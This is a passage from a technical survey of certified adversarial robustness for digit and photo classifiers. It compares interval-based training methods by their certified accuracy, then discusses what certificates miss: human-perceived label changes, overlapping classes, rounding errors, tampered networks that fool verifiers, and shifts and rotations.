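The original schedule raised ε over hundreds of passes through the training set. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened it by rescaling the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a steady rate from layer to layer. They also added a penalty that controls how many neurons are on or off, and normalised each layer's values before its ReLUs. A current recipe for MNIST uses 70 passes, including one at ε = 0 and 20 in which ε rises.

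### Wong and Kolter's loss against intervals

Wong and Kolter had already trained networks with the formula for L, taking each mⱼ from their backward pass through the dual problem. On a typical network this bound is much tighter than the interval bound, but it takes longer to compute. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training set on their smallest network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, interval training 3.5, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps 8.5. Training with Wong and Kolter's loss took two minutes, even with random projections to speed up the calculation.

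Training with the looser interval bound also produced better networks. At ε = 0.1, a mixed-integer solver certified 97.77 per cent of test digits for the interval-trained network and 96.99 per cent for the one trained with the dual loss. At ε = 0.3, it certified 91.95 per cent for the interval-trained network and 73.08 per cent for the dual-trained one. The ε = 0.3 interval-trained network also misclassified only 1.7 per cent of clean digits, compared with 13.5 per cent for the dual-trained network.

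The two sets of results differed in more than the bound used. The interval results also included a larger network that Gowal and colleagues could not train with the dual loss. They trained the interval networks for larger perturbation budgets than they tested, 0.2 for the test at 0.1 and 0.4 for the test at 0.3, because this improved results on new digits. Tjeng and colleagues had certified slightly more on their largest dual-trained networks, 97.26 and 75.81 per cent. Even so, the difference at ε = 0.3 is too large for these details to explain easily.

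After training, the intervals were no longer loose. At ε = 0.3, the intervals alone certified 91.79 per cent of the digits, and the exact solver certified only 16 more of the 10,000 images. At ε = 0.1, it certified 69 more.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Tighter relaxations can make the loss jump. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, CROWN bounds the output h from below with h ≥ z if u > −l, and with h ≥ 0 otherwise. If the margin is 0.5 + h and z ranges from −1 to u, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 at u = 0.99 but −0.5 at u = 1.01. A tiny change in the weights can therefore turn a certified image into an uncertified one, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. Interval arithmetic gives 0.5 in both cases, and its bounds always change continuously with the weights. Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute the poor results of tighter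 relaxations to such discontinuities, a lack of smoothness and high sensitivity.

Training can also change the network so that its interval bounds are tighter. In the two-neuron example, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bound is loose because increasing x₂ raises x₁ + x₂ but lowers x₁ − x₂. If both neurons computed x₁ + x₂, a single input would produce both worst cases and the bound would be exact, but the network would compute a different function. Interval training favours weights whose effects add up instead of cancelling, which restricts what a network of a given size can learn.

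Mao and colleagues measured this restriction using a linear approximation of the network near each image. They divided the width of the narrowest valid output range by the width of the range that intervals give, so a ratio of 1 means the intervals are exact. At ε = 0.1, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to 0, so forcing the intervals to be tight was unnecessary and even harmful. Networks trained for ε = 0.3 had much higher ratios, and among them lower ratios no longer reliably accompanied higher certified accuracy.

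Interval training also switches many neurons off. A neuron whose input is at most 0 throughout its range outputs exactly 0, so it doesn't widen later intervals, but it also doesn't contribute to the classification. In an ordinarily trained network of the same design, a clean digit activates about 43 per cent of the neurons. At ε = 0.1, two of the newer methods left fewer neurons active than plain IBP did and still had higher clean and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more active than IBP, which had trouble maintaining its clean accuracy. Success seems to depend on whether training can keep the neurons that a task needs, because a neuron that has switched off for every image is hard to switch on again.

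CROWN-IBP (2020) combines the two kinds of bound, using intervals for the hidden neurons and a single linear backward pass for the scores. It can shift gradually to pure intervals as ε rises. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of each margin, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Since the full interval loss restricts the network so strongly, most recent methods apply only part of it:

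- SABR runs PGD to find a bad image within the budget, then propagates a smaller box around that image. With boxes 40 per cent as wide as the full one (an invented setting), the first-layer ranges also shrink to 40 per cent.
- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses intervals for the first part and a PGD attack on the resulting ranges for the second. The intervals overestimate the worst loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same with SABR's smaller boxes.
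- MTL-IBP computes an attack loss and an interval loss separately and minimises (1 − α) times the first plus α times the second.

None of these losses is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. In 784 dimensions, a box 40 per cent as wide covers about 10⁻³¹² of the full box's volume, so SABR's loss leaves out nearly all the allowed images. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the full budget.

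*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) changes the attack half of the mixture. Its method, AD-CERT, uses a second network, the teacher, that has already had adversarial training. The teacher classifies the clean digit, and the network in training learns to match those ten probabilities on the attacked digit. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target, whereas the usual attack loss can always fall further if the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

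Their settings show how much the right mixture depends on the budget. For ε = 0.1 they gave the interval loss a weight of only 0.0075, although they computed that loss at a training budget of 0.2. For ε = 0.3 they gave it a weight of 0.5. On small colour photographs, they held the budget fixed and varied the weight. As they lowered the weight, clean accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

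### Training for stable neurons

An exact verifier spends its time splitting unstable neurons, which are those whose input range includes zero, so another option is to train the network to have fewer of them. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 by penalizing such neurons during training. According to Gowal and colleagues, the penalty gives no useful measure of certified accuracy during training, but a mixed-integer solver can verify the finished network efficiently.

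The reported certified accuracies for this method are 95.60 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 80.68 per cent at ε = 0.3. The second figure is higher than the dual loss achieved but much lower than IBP's. PGD misled the same network on only 7.95 per cent of digits at ε = 0.3, so 11.4 per cent withstood the attack without being certified. Having fewer unstable neurons makes a proof easier to find, but a proof exists only if the margin stays positive.

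Training on a bound reduces the number of unstable neurons without a separate penalty for them. This was already true of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in newer networks by adding random noise to each digit 50 times and counting the neurons that switched. At ε = 0.1, networks trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as those trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

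Binarised networks restrict their weights and hidden outputs to a few fixed values, such as −1 and 1, so no neuron has a sloping section that a verifier must relax. If the pixels are rounded too, a verifier can write the whole robustness question as a logic formula and give it to a logic solver. Training these networks uses the same smooth substitute for rounding that attackers use against rounded pixels.

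### Certified accuracy on MNIST since 2018

The table collects the main results. The 2018 figures come from Gowal and colleagues, who retrained the dual-loss networks themselves and took the stability penalty figures from its inventors. The 2024 figures come from Mao and colleagues, who retrained all six methods with the same code. CNN7 has seven layers, some convolutional and the rest fully connected.

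| Year | Training | Network | Verifier | Clean, ε = 0.1 (%) | Certified, ε = 0.1 (%) | Clean, ε = 0.3 (%) | Certified, ε = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dual loss | Convolutional | Mixed-integer | 98.92 | 96.99 | 86.48 | 73.08 |
| 2018 | Stability penalty | Convolutional | Mixed-integer | 98.95 | 95.60 | 97.33 | 80.68 |
| 2018 | IBP | Convolutional | Mixed-integer | 98.94 | 97.77 | 98.34 | 91.95 |
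| 2024 | IBP | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 98.87 | 98.26 | 98.54 | 93.80 |
| 2024 | CROWN-IBP | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 98.94 | 98.21 | 98.48 | 93.90 |
| 2024 | SABR | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 99.08 | 98.40 | 98.66 | 93.68 |
| 2024 | TAPS | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 99.16 | 98.52 | 98.56 | 93.95 |
| 2024 | STAPS | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 99.11 | 98.47 | 98.74 | 93.64 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 99.18 | 98.37 | 98.74 | 93.90 |
| 2026 | IBP, retuned | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | – | – | 98.52 | 94.00 |
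| 2026 | AD-CERT | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 99.25 | 98.53 | 98.85 | 93.98 |

The retuned IBP result comes from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies 99.50 per cent of clean digits correctly. Compared with that network, the best certified networks misclassify about 25 more clean digits in 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and 65 more at ε = 0.3.

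Most of the progress at ε = 0.3 came from training IBP better. Before Mao and colleagues retuned the methods, the highest published certified accuracy among the newer ones was 93.62 per cent, against 93.10 for IBP. Retuning alone raised IBP to 93.80 per cent, a larger gain than the newer methods had made over it. Part of the improvement came from fixing errors in how earlier code normalised each layer's values during training. Kaulen and colleagues then searched over many more settings, with 300 training runs per method, and raised plain IBP to 94.00 per cent. IBP certified two more of the 10,000 test images than AD-CERT, although AD-CERT classified 33 more clean images correctly.

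Differences this small are weak evidence about which method is best. If the test digits were a random sample, a certified accuracy of 94 per cent would have a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, or 24 images. The two studies also used different verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues gave theirs 300 seconds per image on MNIST and think a longer limit might have certified more. Their search did not find the best settings for every method, since their CROWN-IBP networks reached only 93.25 per cent. The two studies also quote different figures for SABR's original result at ε = 0.3, 93.40 per cent in one and 92.98 per cent in the other.

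Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on the test set, which they describe as common practice. This is a problem because the choice of settings can benefit from chance features of those images. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the test results were worse. They did not repeat it on MNIST, so the size of the effect there is unknown. They conclude that interval-based certified training has probably reached a performance barrier on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

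### Proved vulnerable or undecided

Few of the remaining digits are waiting for a better verifier. Mao and colleagues combined PGD with the search for adversarial examples inside the complete verifier, so for each network they could separate images with a known adversarial example from images that neither side had settled. The results for TAPS, out of 10,000 test digits, were:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
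|---|---|---|
| Misread without any change | 84 | 144 |
| Read correctly, but with a known adversarial example | 58 | 390 |
| Undecided | 6 | 71 |
| Certified | 9,852 | 9,395 |

At ε = 0.3, a perfect verifier could raise this network's certified accuracy to 94.66 per cent at most, so any further gain would require a different network. AD-CERT's results are similar. Only 2 of 10,000 digits withstood AutoAttack but were not certified at ε = 0.1, compared with 66 at ε = 0.3. Some of these digits may still be vulnerable.

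The methods tend to fail on the same digits. At ε = 0.3, all six 2024 networks certified 9,180 test digits, and none of them certified another 452. If failures were independent, all six would be expected to certify only 6,816 digits, and almost none would be left without a certificate. Because of the 452 shared failures, even picking the best of the six networks for each digit would certify only 95.48 per cent. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training could use this by starting with easy digits.

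Even when several networks fail on the same digit, another classifier might still read it robustly. Any two MNIST images of different digits are far enough apart that boxes with ε = 0.3 around them never overlap. The difficulty is learning a rule that is also robust on new digits. Adversarial training, which does not have to produce a certifiable network, does only slightly better than certified training. EDAC reached 95.02 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, which is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

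### Why the success carries over only partly to photographs

The same methods do much worse on CIFAR-10, even though the budgets there are at most about a tenth as large. The table compares ordinary training with AD-CERT and its adversarially trained teachers, all using the CNN7 design. The figures for ordinary training come from Mao and colleagues, and the rest come from Melis and colleagues.

| | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
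|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean (%) | 99.50 | 99.50 | 91.27 | 91.27 |
| Teacher, clean (%) | 99.47 | 99.43 | 88.67 | 73.55 |
| AD-CERT, clean (%) | 99.25 | 98.85 | 79.21 | 53.69 |
| Teacher, under AutoAttack (%) | 98.97 | 93.83 | 72.41 | 41.99 |
| AD-CERT, under AutoAttack (%) | 98.55 | 94.64 | 68.39 | 36.69 |
| AD-CERT, certified (%) | 98.53 | 93.98 | 65.08 | 35.84 |

Misclassification is a bigger obstacle than verification. At 8/255, the network misclassified 46 per cent of the photographs before any attack, while fewer than 1 per cent survived AutoAttack without getting a certificate. Much of the difficulty also arises before certification. Adversarial training lowered the teacher's clean accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the teacher withstood AutoAttack on only 42 per cent of images. Making the network certifiable then lowered clean accuracy by another 20 points,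 but accuracy under attack by only 5.

Differences between the images probably explain part of the contrast. Digit pixels are nearly all blank or inked, so a network can discard small changes with a threshold and lose little information. In a photograph, a faint difference in shade may distinguish a cat from a dog. Classifying photographs also requires a greater variety of features. Mao and colleagues found that some certified training methods could keep more neurons active than plain IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, but none could on photographs at 8/255.

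On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP improved on IBP mainly at the smaller budget. At 2/255, the 2024 version of MTL-IBP certified 64.41 per cent of photographs and IBP certified 55.99 per cent, so reducing the weight of the interval loss clearly helped. At 8/255, the figures were almost equal, at 35.41 and 35.28 per cent. Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal progress at the larger budget since the first interval-trained networks, and they recommend that research focus on that budget.

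SortNet uses a different architecture, which limits how far each layer can enlarge a change to the image. At 8/255 its certified accuracy is 40.39 per cent, about 4.5 points above AD-CERT, and it also classifies slightly more clean photographs correctly. The limit at this budget therefore comes partly from ReLU networks and the ways of training them. SortNet has no such advantage on MNIST, where at ε = 0.3 it certifies 93.40 per cent of the digits, slightly fewer than the best ReLU networks.

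## What a certificate for a digit does not cover

At ε = 0.3, the best digit networks now have certificates for about 94 per cent of the test images. Each certificate proves that the network, as a mathematical function, gives the same answer for every version of one image within ε of the original. It does not prove that this answer is right for the altered image, or that the program running the network computes exactly that function. It also does not cover changes larger than ε, even one as harmless as moving the digit slightly to one side.

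### Changes that turn one digit into another

Certificates are based on the assumption that an altered image still shows the same digit. At ε = 0.4, blank paper can darken to 40 per cent grey while full ink fades to 60 per cent, so a new stroke can be almost as dark as a faded original one. People may then see a different digit, but the certificate still guarantees that the classifier will give its original answer.

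In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often a change within the budget makes people see a different digit. For each of 100 test images, their program looked for the closest image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide changes to the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered test images by hand, in a pixel editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on the new digit.

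| ε (ℓ∞) | Success, altered by program (%) | Success, altered by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

The unaltered digits caused no such trouble, since everyone agreed on 98 out of 100.

The researchers tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original answer 96 times but agreed with people only 63 times. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the 50 images altered by hand. The proof behind the 87 per cent is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

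These figures imply a limit on the share of digits that can be certified for any network that reads them as people do. If people see a different digit in some allowed version of an image, such a network must change its answer too, so that image cannot be certified. At ε = 0.3 the program alone succeeded on 21 of 100 images, so at most about 79 per cent of digits can be certified for such a network. With only 100 images that limit could be off by about 8 points, but the certified accuracy of 94 per cent is still well above it. Some of that accuracy must therefore come from keeping the same answer when people see a different digit.

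Training doesn't penalise this, because MNIST contains almost no in-between images. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and boxes of ε = 0.3 around images of different digits never overlap. A network can therefore rely on features that people would not use. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of pixels darker than half grey, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST. Changes of 0.4 barely affect this count, since they can't make a blank pixel darker than half grey or a fully inked one lighter than it.

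At a smaller budget of ε = 0.1, a digit keeps at least 80 per cent of its contrast. Few alterations should then change what people see unless the digit was already ambiguous, though the human study did not include this budget. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4, larger budgets led to less agreement with people on the altered images. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

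The undefended network also did poorly. On the images that people saw as a new digit at ε = 0.3, it agreed with them 33 per cent of the time, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did. There were only about 20 such images, so each one changes the percentage by about 5 points. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports an earlier study, also with 40 people, in which five models misread all the successful ℓ∞ alterations, with a single exception.

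### A limit from overlapping classes

Some images may be impossible to certify for any classifier. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach when the same image can belong to more than one class. They prove that requiring robustness has the same effect as blurring each class over the perturbation budget, which can only increase the overlap between classes.

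Some images cannot be certified even when the classes touch without overlapping. Suppose images are points on a line, with one class spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. A classifier that switches its answer at 1 makes no mistakes. But if an attacker can move an image by up to 0.1, no image between 0.9 and 1.1 can have a certificate. That is a tenth of all images, and moving the switching point does not help.

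Zhang and Sun know the exact distribution of Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset. Its Bayes error is 8.54 per cent, and they calculate that no classifier can exceed 85.72 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 0.15. A network with certified training reached 84.24 per cent, close to this limit.

For real images they had to estimate the distribution, so the results are harder to trust. They put the limit for CIFAR-10 at 67.49 per cent for a budget of 2/255, when the best published certified accuracy was 62.84 per cent. AD-CERT has since reached 65.08 per cent, which is still below the limit, but its adversarially trained teacher kept 72.41 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Either AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for about 5 per cent of the images, or the limit is too low. The second is quite possible, because a few thousand images per class give only a poor estimate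 of a distribution in 3,072 dimensions.

Zhang and Sun did not calculate a limit for MNIST. In a companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), they grant that the Bayes error may seem irrelevant to datasets like MNIST, where each image has one definite label. They answer that cameras and compression lose information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed about more than a third of them. This argument is weaker for digits, because people in the human study labelled them almost unanimously. The overlap limit also depends on images that actually occur, and in-between digits hardly occur in MNIST. The overlap limit therefore probably explains only a small part of the missing certificates. The limit from the human study applies only to networks that agree with people.

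The companion paper considers a weaker requirement, under which a network may misread a small share κ of the allowed images. This raised the estimated limit by more than 27 percentage points on the image datasets, but it gives up most of the protection against attacks. For the best classifier under this rule, the ℓ∞ budget within which every image is guaranteed to get the same answer is only

ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/d))

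For a digit with d = 784, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, that comes to 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. An attacker does not choose images at random, and in 784 dimensions a region of misclassified images that fills a tenth of the box can come very close to the original digit.

### Adversarial examples that people would accept

A verifier can also be too strict. If a handwritten digit looks like both a 4 and a 9, a network can reasonably switch between the two, but the verifier will report an adversarial example. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) counted such cases among the adversarial examples that α,β-CROWN found for three ordinarily trained MNIST networks, using 1,000 images and budgets of 0.03 and 0.05.

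Since nobody could inspect every case, the researchers first counted an answer as acceptable if at least three of nine other digit networks gave it. By this test, 190 of the 3,320 adversarial examples, or 5.7 per cent, had acceptable answers. (The reported 6.9 per cent matches only one network at ε = 0.03.) They then checked the 695 examples from that network by hand. Of the 48 answers that had passed the test, 13 were real errors, and of the 647 that had failed, 44 were acceptable. That makes 79 acceptable answers, or 11.4 per cent, although the paper gives 12.86.

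As a remedy, Afzal and colleagues had the judges label the original image first and set the verifier to ignore any label the judges had given. On the same network, the share of acceptable readings among the reported errors fell to 3.2 per cent, and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307. This helps with ambiguous handwriting, but it depends on the nine judges, which have weaknesses of their own. The main finding about these networks still holds, since nearly nine in ten of the adversarial examples checked by hand were real misreadings.

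### Rounding and the order of addition

Most of the proofs apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and 64-bit arithmetic keeps about sixteen. Rounding also means that the order of additions can change the result. On an imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, so 1000 + 4 − 1000 gives 0, while 1000 − 1000 + 4 gives 4.

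A neuron in a fully connected digit network adds up to 784 products. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images the computer processes together, and on parallel hardware it can vary from one run to the next. Two copies of the same network can therefore give slightly different scores for the same digit.

Rounding is a particular problem for exact verifiers, which certify an image even if its smallest margin is a billionth. Rounding errors can easily move a score by more than that. Images certified by a cruder method usually have some margin to spare. In 2021, Jia and Rinard attacked verification by exploiting differences between the verified network and the running one. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.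 Another 2021 attack exploited rounding inside the mixed-integer solver.

### Networks that change once deployed

Szász and colleagues built networks that are accurate in one computing environment and inaccurate in another. They started from the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs that Wong and Kolter had trained with their linear bound, and added hidden components that respond to the precision or the order of the arithmetic and can switch the network to wrong answers. On one graphics processor, the same altered network classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent one at a time.

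Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including Tjeng and colleagues' solver, DeepPoly and several versions of CROWN, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them. All ten failed on a network whose behaviour depended on precision. For three networks whose behaviour depended on the order of addition, all ten verifiers passed on the easiest, four passed on the second and none passed on the hardest. The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers' failure on it concerns what could happen on some other machine.

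Interval arithmetic remains valid for the deployed network if the network adds terms in the same order and at the same precision as the verifier. Szász and colleagues proved that if the order can vary, then for some inputs, some order gives a result outside the computed interval. A sum of hundreds of terms has too many orders to check, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. They suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in the deployed system and making the verifier follow every step. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

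### How much rounding matters for an ordinary network

These attacks require someone who can tamper with the weights. Murray studied Lipschitz certificates for unmodified networks, searching for pairs of images that are certified as safe but that the 32-bit network classifies differently. Such pairs exist for his MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard MNIST radius of 0.3, an attack restricted to whole grey levels found no false certificate for any test digit.

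The result changed when Murray altered the MNIST network's weights to make its rounding errors about a million times larger. In real arithmetic the network stayed almost the same. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test digits. For 24 of them, the attack found an image that was within the radius but that the running network classified differently. The true number may be higher, because the search can miss some.

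Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two images are, so no slope limit, however large, holds for the network as it runs on a computer. Murray's repair keeps the slope limit for the network in exact arithmetic and separately calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius. The margin then has to cover both the change allowed by the slope limit and the rounding error. The method also rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the computer to store, and tracks the rounding in its own calculations.

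The repaired check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It is still fast, and the extra allowance reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 network. Murray verified the underlying theory with a proof assistant, but the program that runs the check is a separate implementation and has no such proof. The theory covers fully connected networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, introduce no rounding, and it assumes standard floating-point arithmetic.

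### Shifts and rotations

Sliding a digit one pixel to the side leaves it just as readable, but the change is large in the usual norms. If a vertical stroke of full ink is 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, moving it one pixel sideways switches 40 pixels between blank and full ink. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, more than three times the larger standard budget, and an ℓ2 size of √40, or about 6.3, four times the radius of 1.58 at which researchers often certify digits.

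Whole-pixel shifts can be checked without a verifier. If a digit may move by up to two pixels in each direction, there are only 25 versions, and running the network on all of them shows whether any shift changes the prediction. The deployed network could still give a different result if it runs differently and so rounds differently.

Rotations need a proof because the angle can take any value, but ordinary ℓ∞ certificates can supply it. Suppose that a program draws the rotated digit by linear interpolation between neighbouring pixels. The corners of the image are 14 pixels across and 14 pixels up or down from its centre. Turning the image by a small angle θ, in radians, therefore moves the point that each pixel samples by at most 14θ in each direction. Since neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1, no pixel changes by more than

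14θ + 14θ = 28θ

A certificate at ε = 0.1 also covers every rotation of up to 0.1/28 radians, about 0.2 degrees. Covering all angles from −10 to 10 degrees would take about 50 certificates, one for each 0.4-degree step. Shifts, including those by fractions of a pixel, can be both horizontal and vertical, and covering all shifts of up to one pixel in each direction would take a little over 200 certificates.

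This is feasible because a rotation depends on only one number instead of 784. The method still covers more than it needs to, since the box around each rotated digit contains many images that no rotation can produce. A verifier that used the angle as its input could exclude them. Parameshwaran and Wang's verification of steering networks likewise used a short list of numbers to cover rotated camera images.

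All 50 proofs have to succeed, so the network must also classify the rotated digits well. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly and then altered within an ℓ∞ budget. As the budget grew, the networks became less robust to the combined attack. Part of that lost robustness may be desirable, because a large budget combined with a rotation can produce an image that people read as a different digit. On the label-changing images, these networks matched people's labels more often than networks trained without rotations and shifts, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

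### New digits and images that are not digits

Certified accuracy on the test set is a reasonable estimate for new digits from the same writers, scaled and centred in the same way. It may not hold for digits from a phone camera, or for writers who form a 1 or a 7 differently. A user could run a fast check on each new image, but without the true label the check can only prove that the network's output is stable. A network that outputs "3" for every image would get a certificate for each one at any budget, so studies usually count a test image towards certified accuracy only if the network also classifies it correctly.

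A certificate also does not establish that an image shows a digit. A network with ten outputs must classify the letter B as one of the ten digits, and if it outputs "8" by a wide enough margin, a verifier will certify that answer. Schott and colleagues had already found that an adversarially trained network could assign high confidence to meaningless patterns, and certification does not remove this fault. The extra output in GloRo Nets flags only answers that a small change to the image could overturn, so it does not flag a stable answer to a meaningless image.

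### The case for pixel budgets

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that pursuing robustness within a norm bound may be "inherently futile" as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples. They explain that researchers adopted this approach because limiting the size of a change made concrete progress possible. The broader goal is for a classifier to agree with people on every image that shows a digit, which only people can check.

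A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every image of a 7 closer to any given 7 than any image of another digit is, so copying the label of the nearest known example would always give the right answer. Zhang and Sun similarly justify comparing each altered image with the original's label on the practical ground that the altered image's true label may be unknown.

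Pixel budgets are easier to defend as a minimum requirement. If a change of 0.03 per pixel alters the answer, the network has usually made a real mistake, as the check by hand showed in about nine in ten cases. A network that passes may still fail on a shifted digit or a letter. Within the budget, however, a valid certificate that also accounts for rounding holds against any future attack, whereas accuracy under attack can fall when someone finds a stronger attack.
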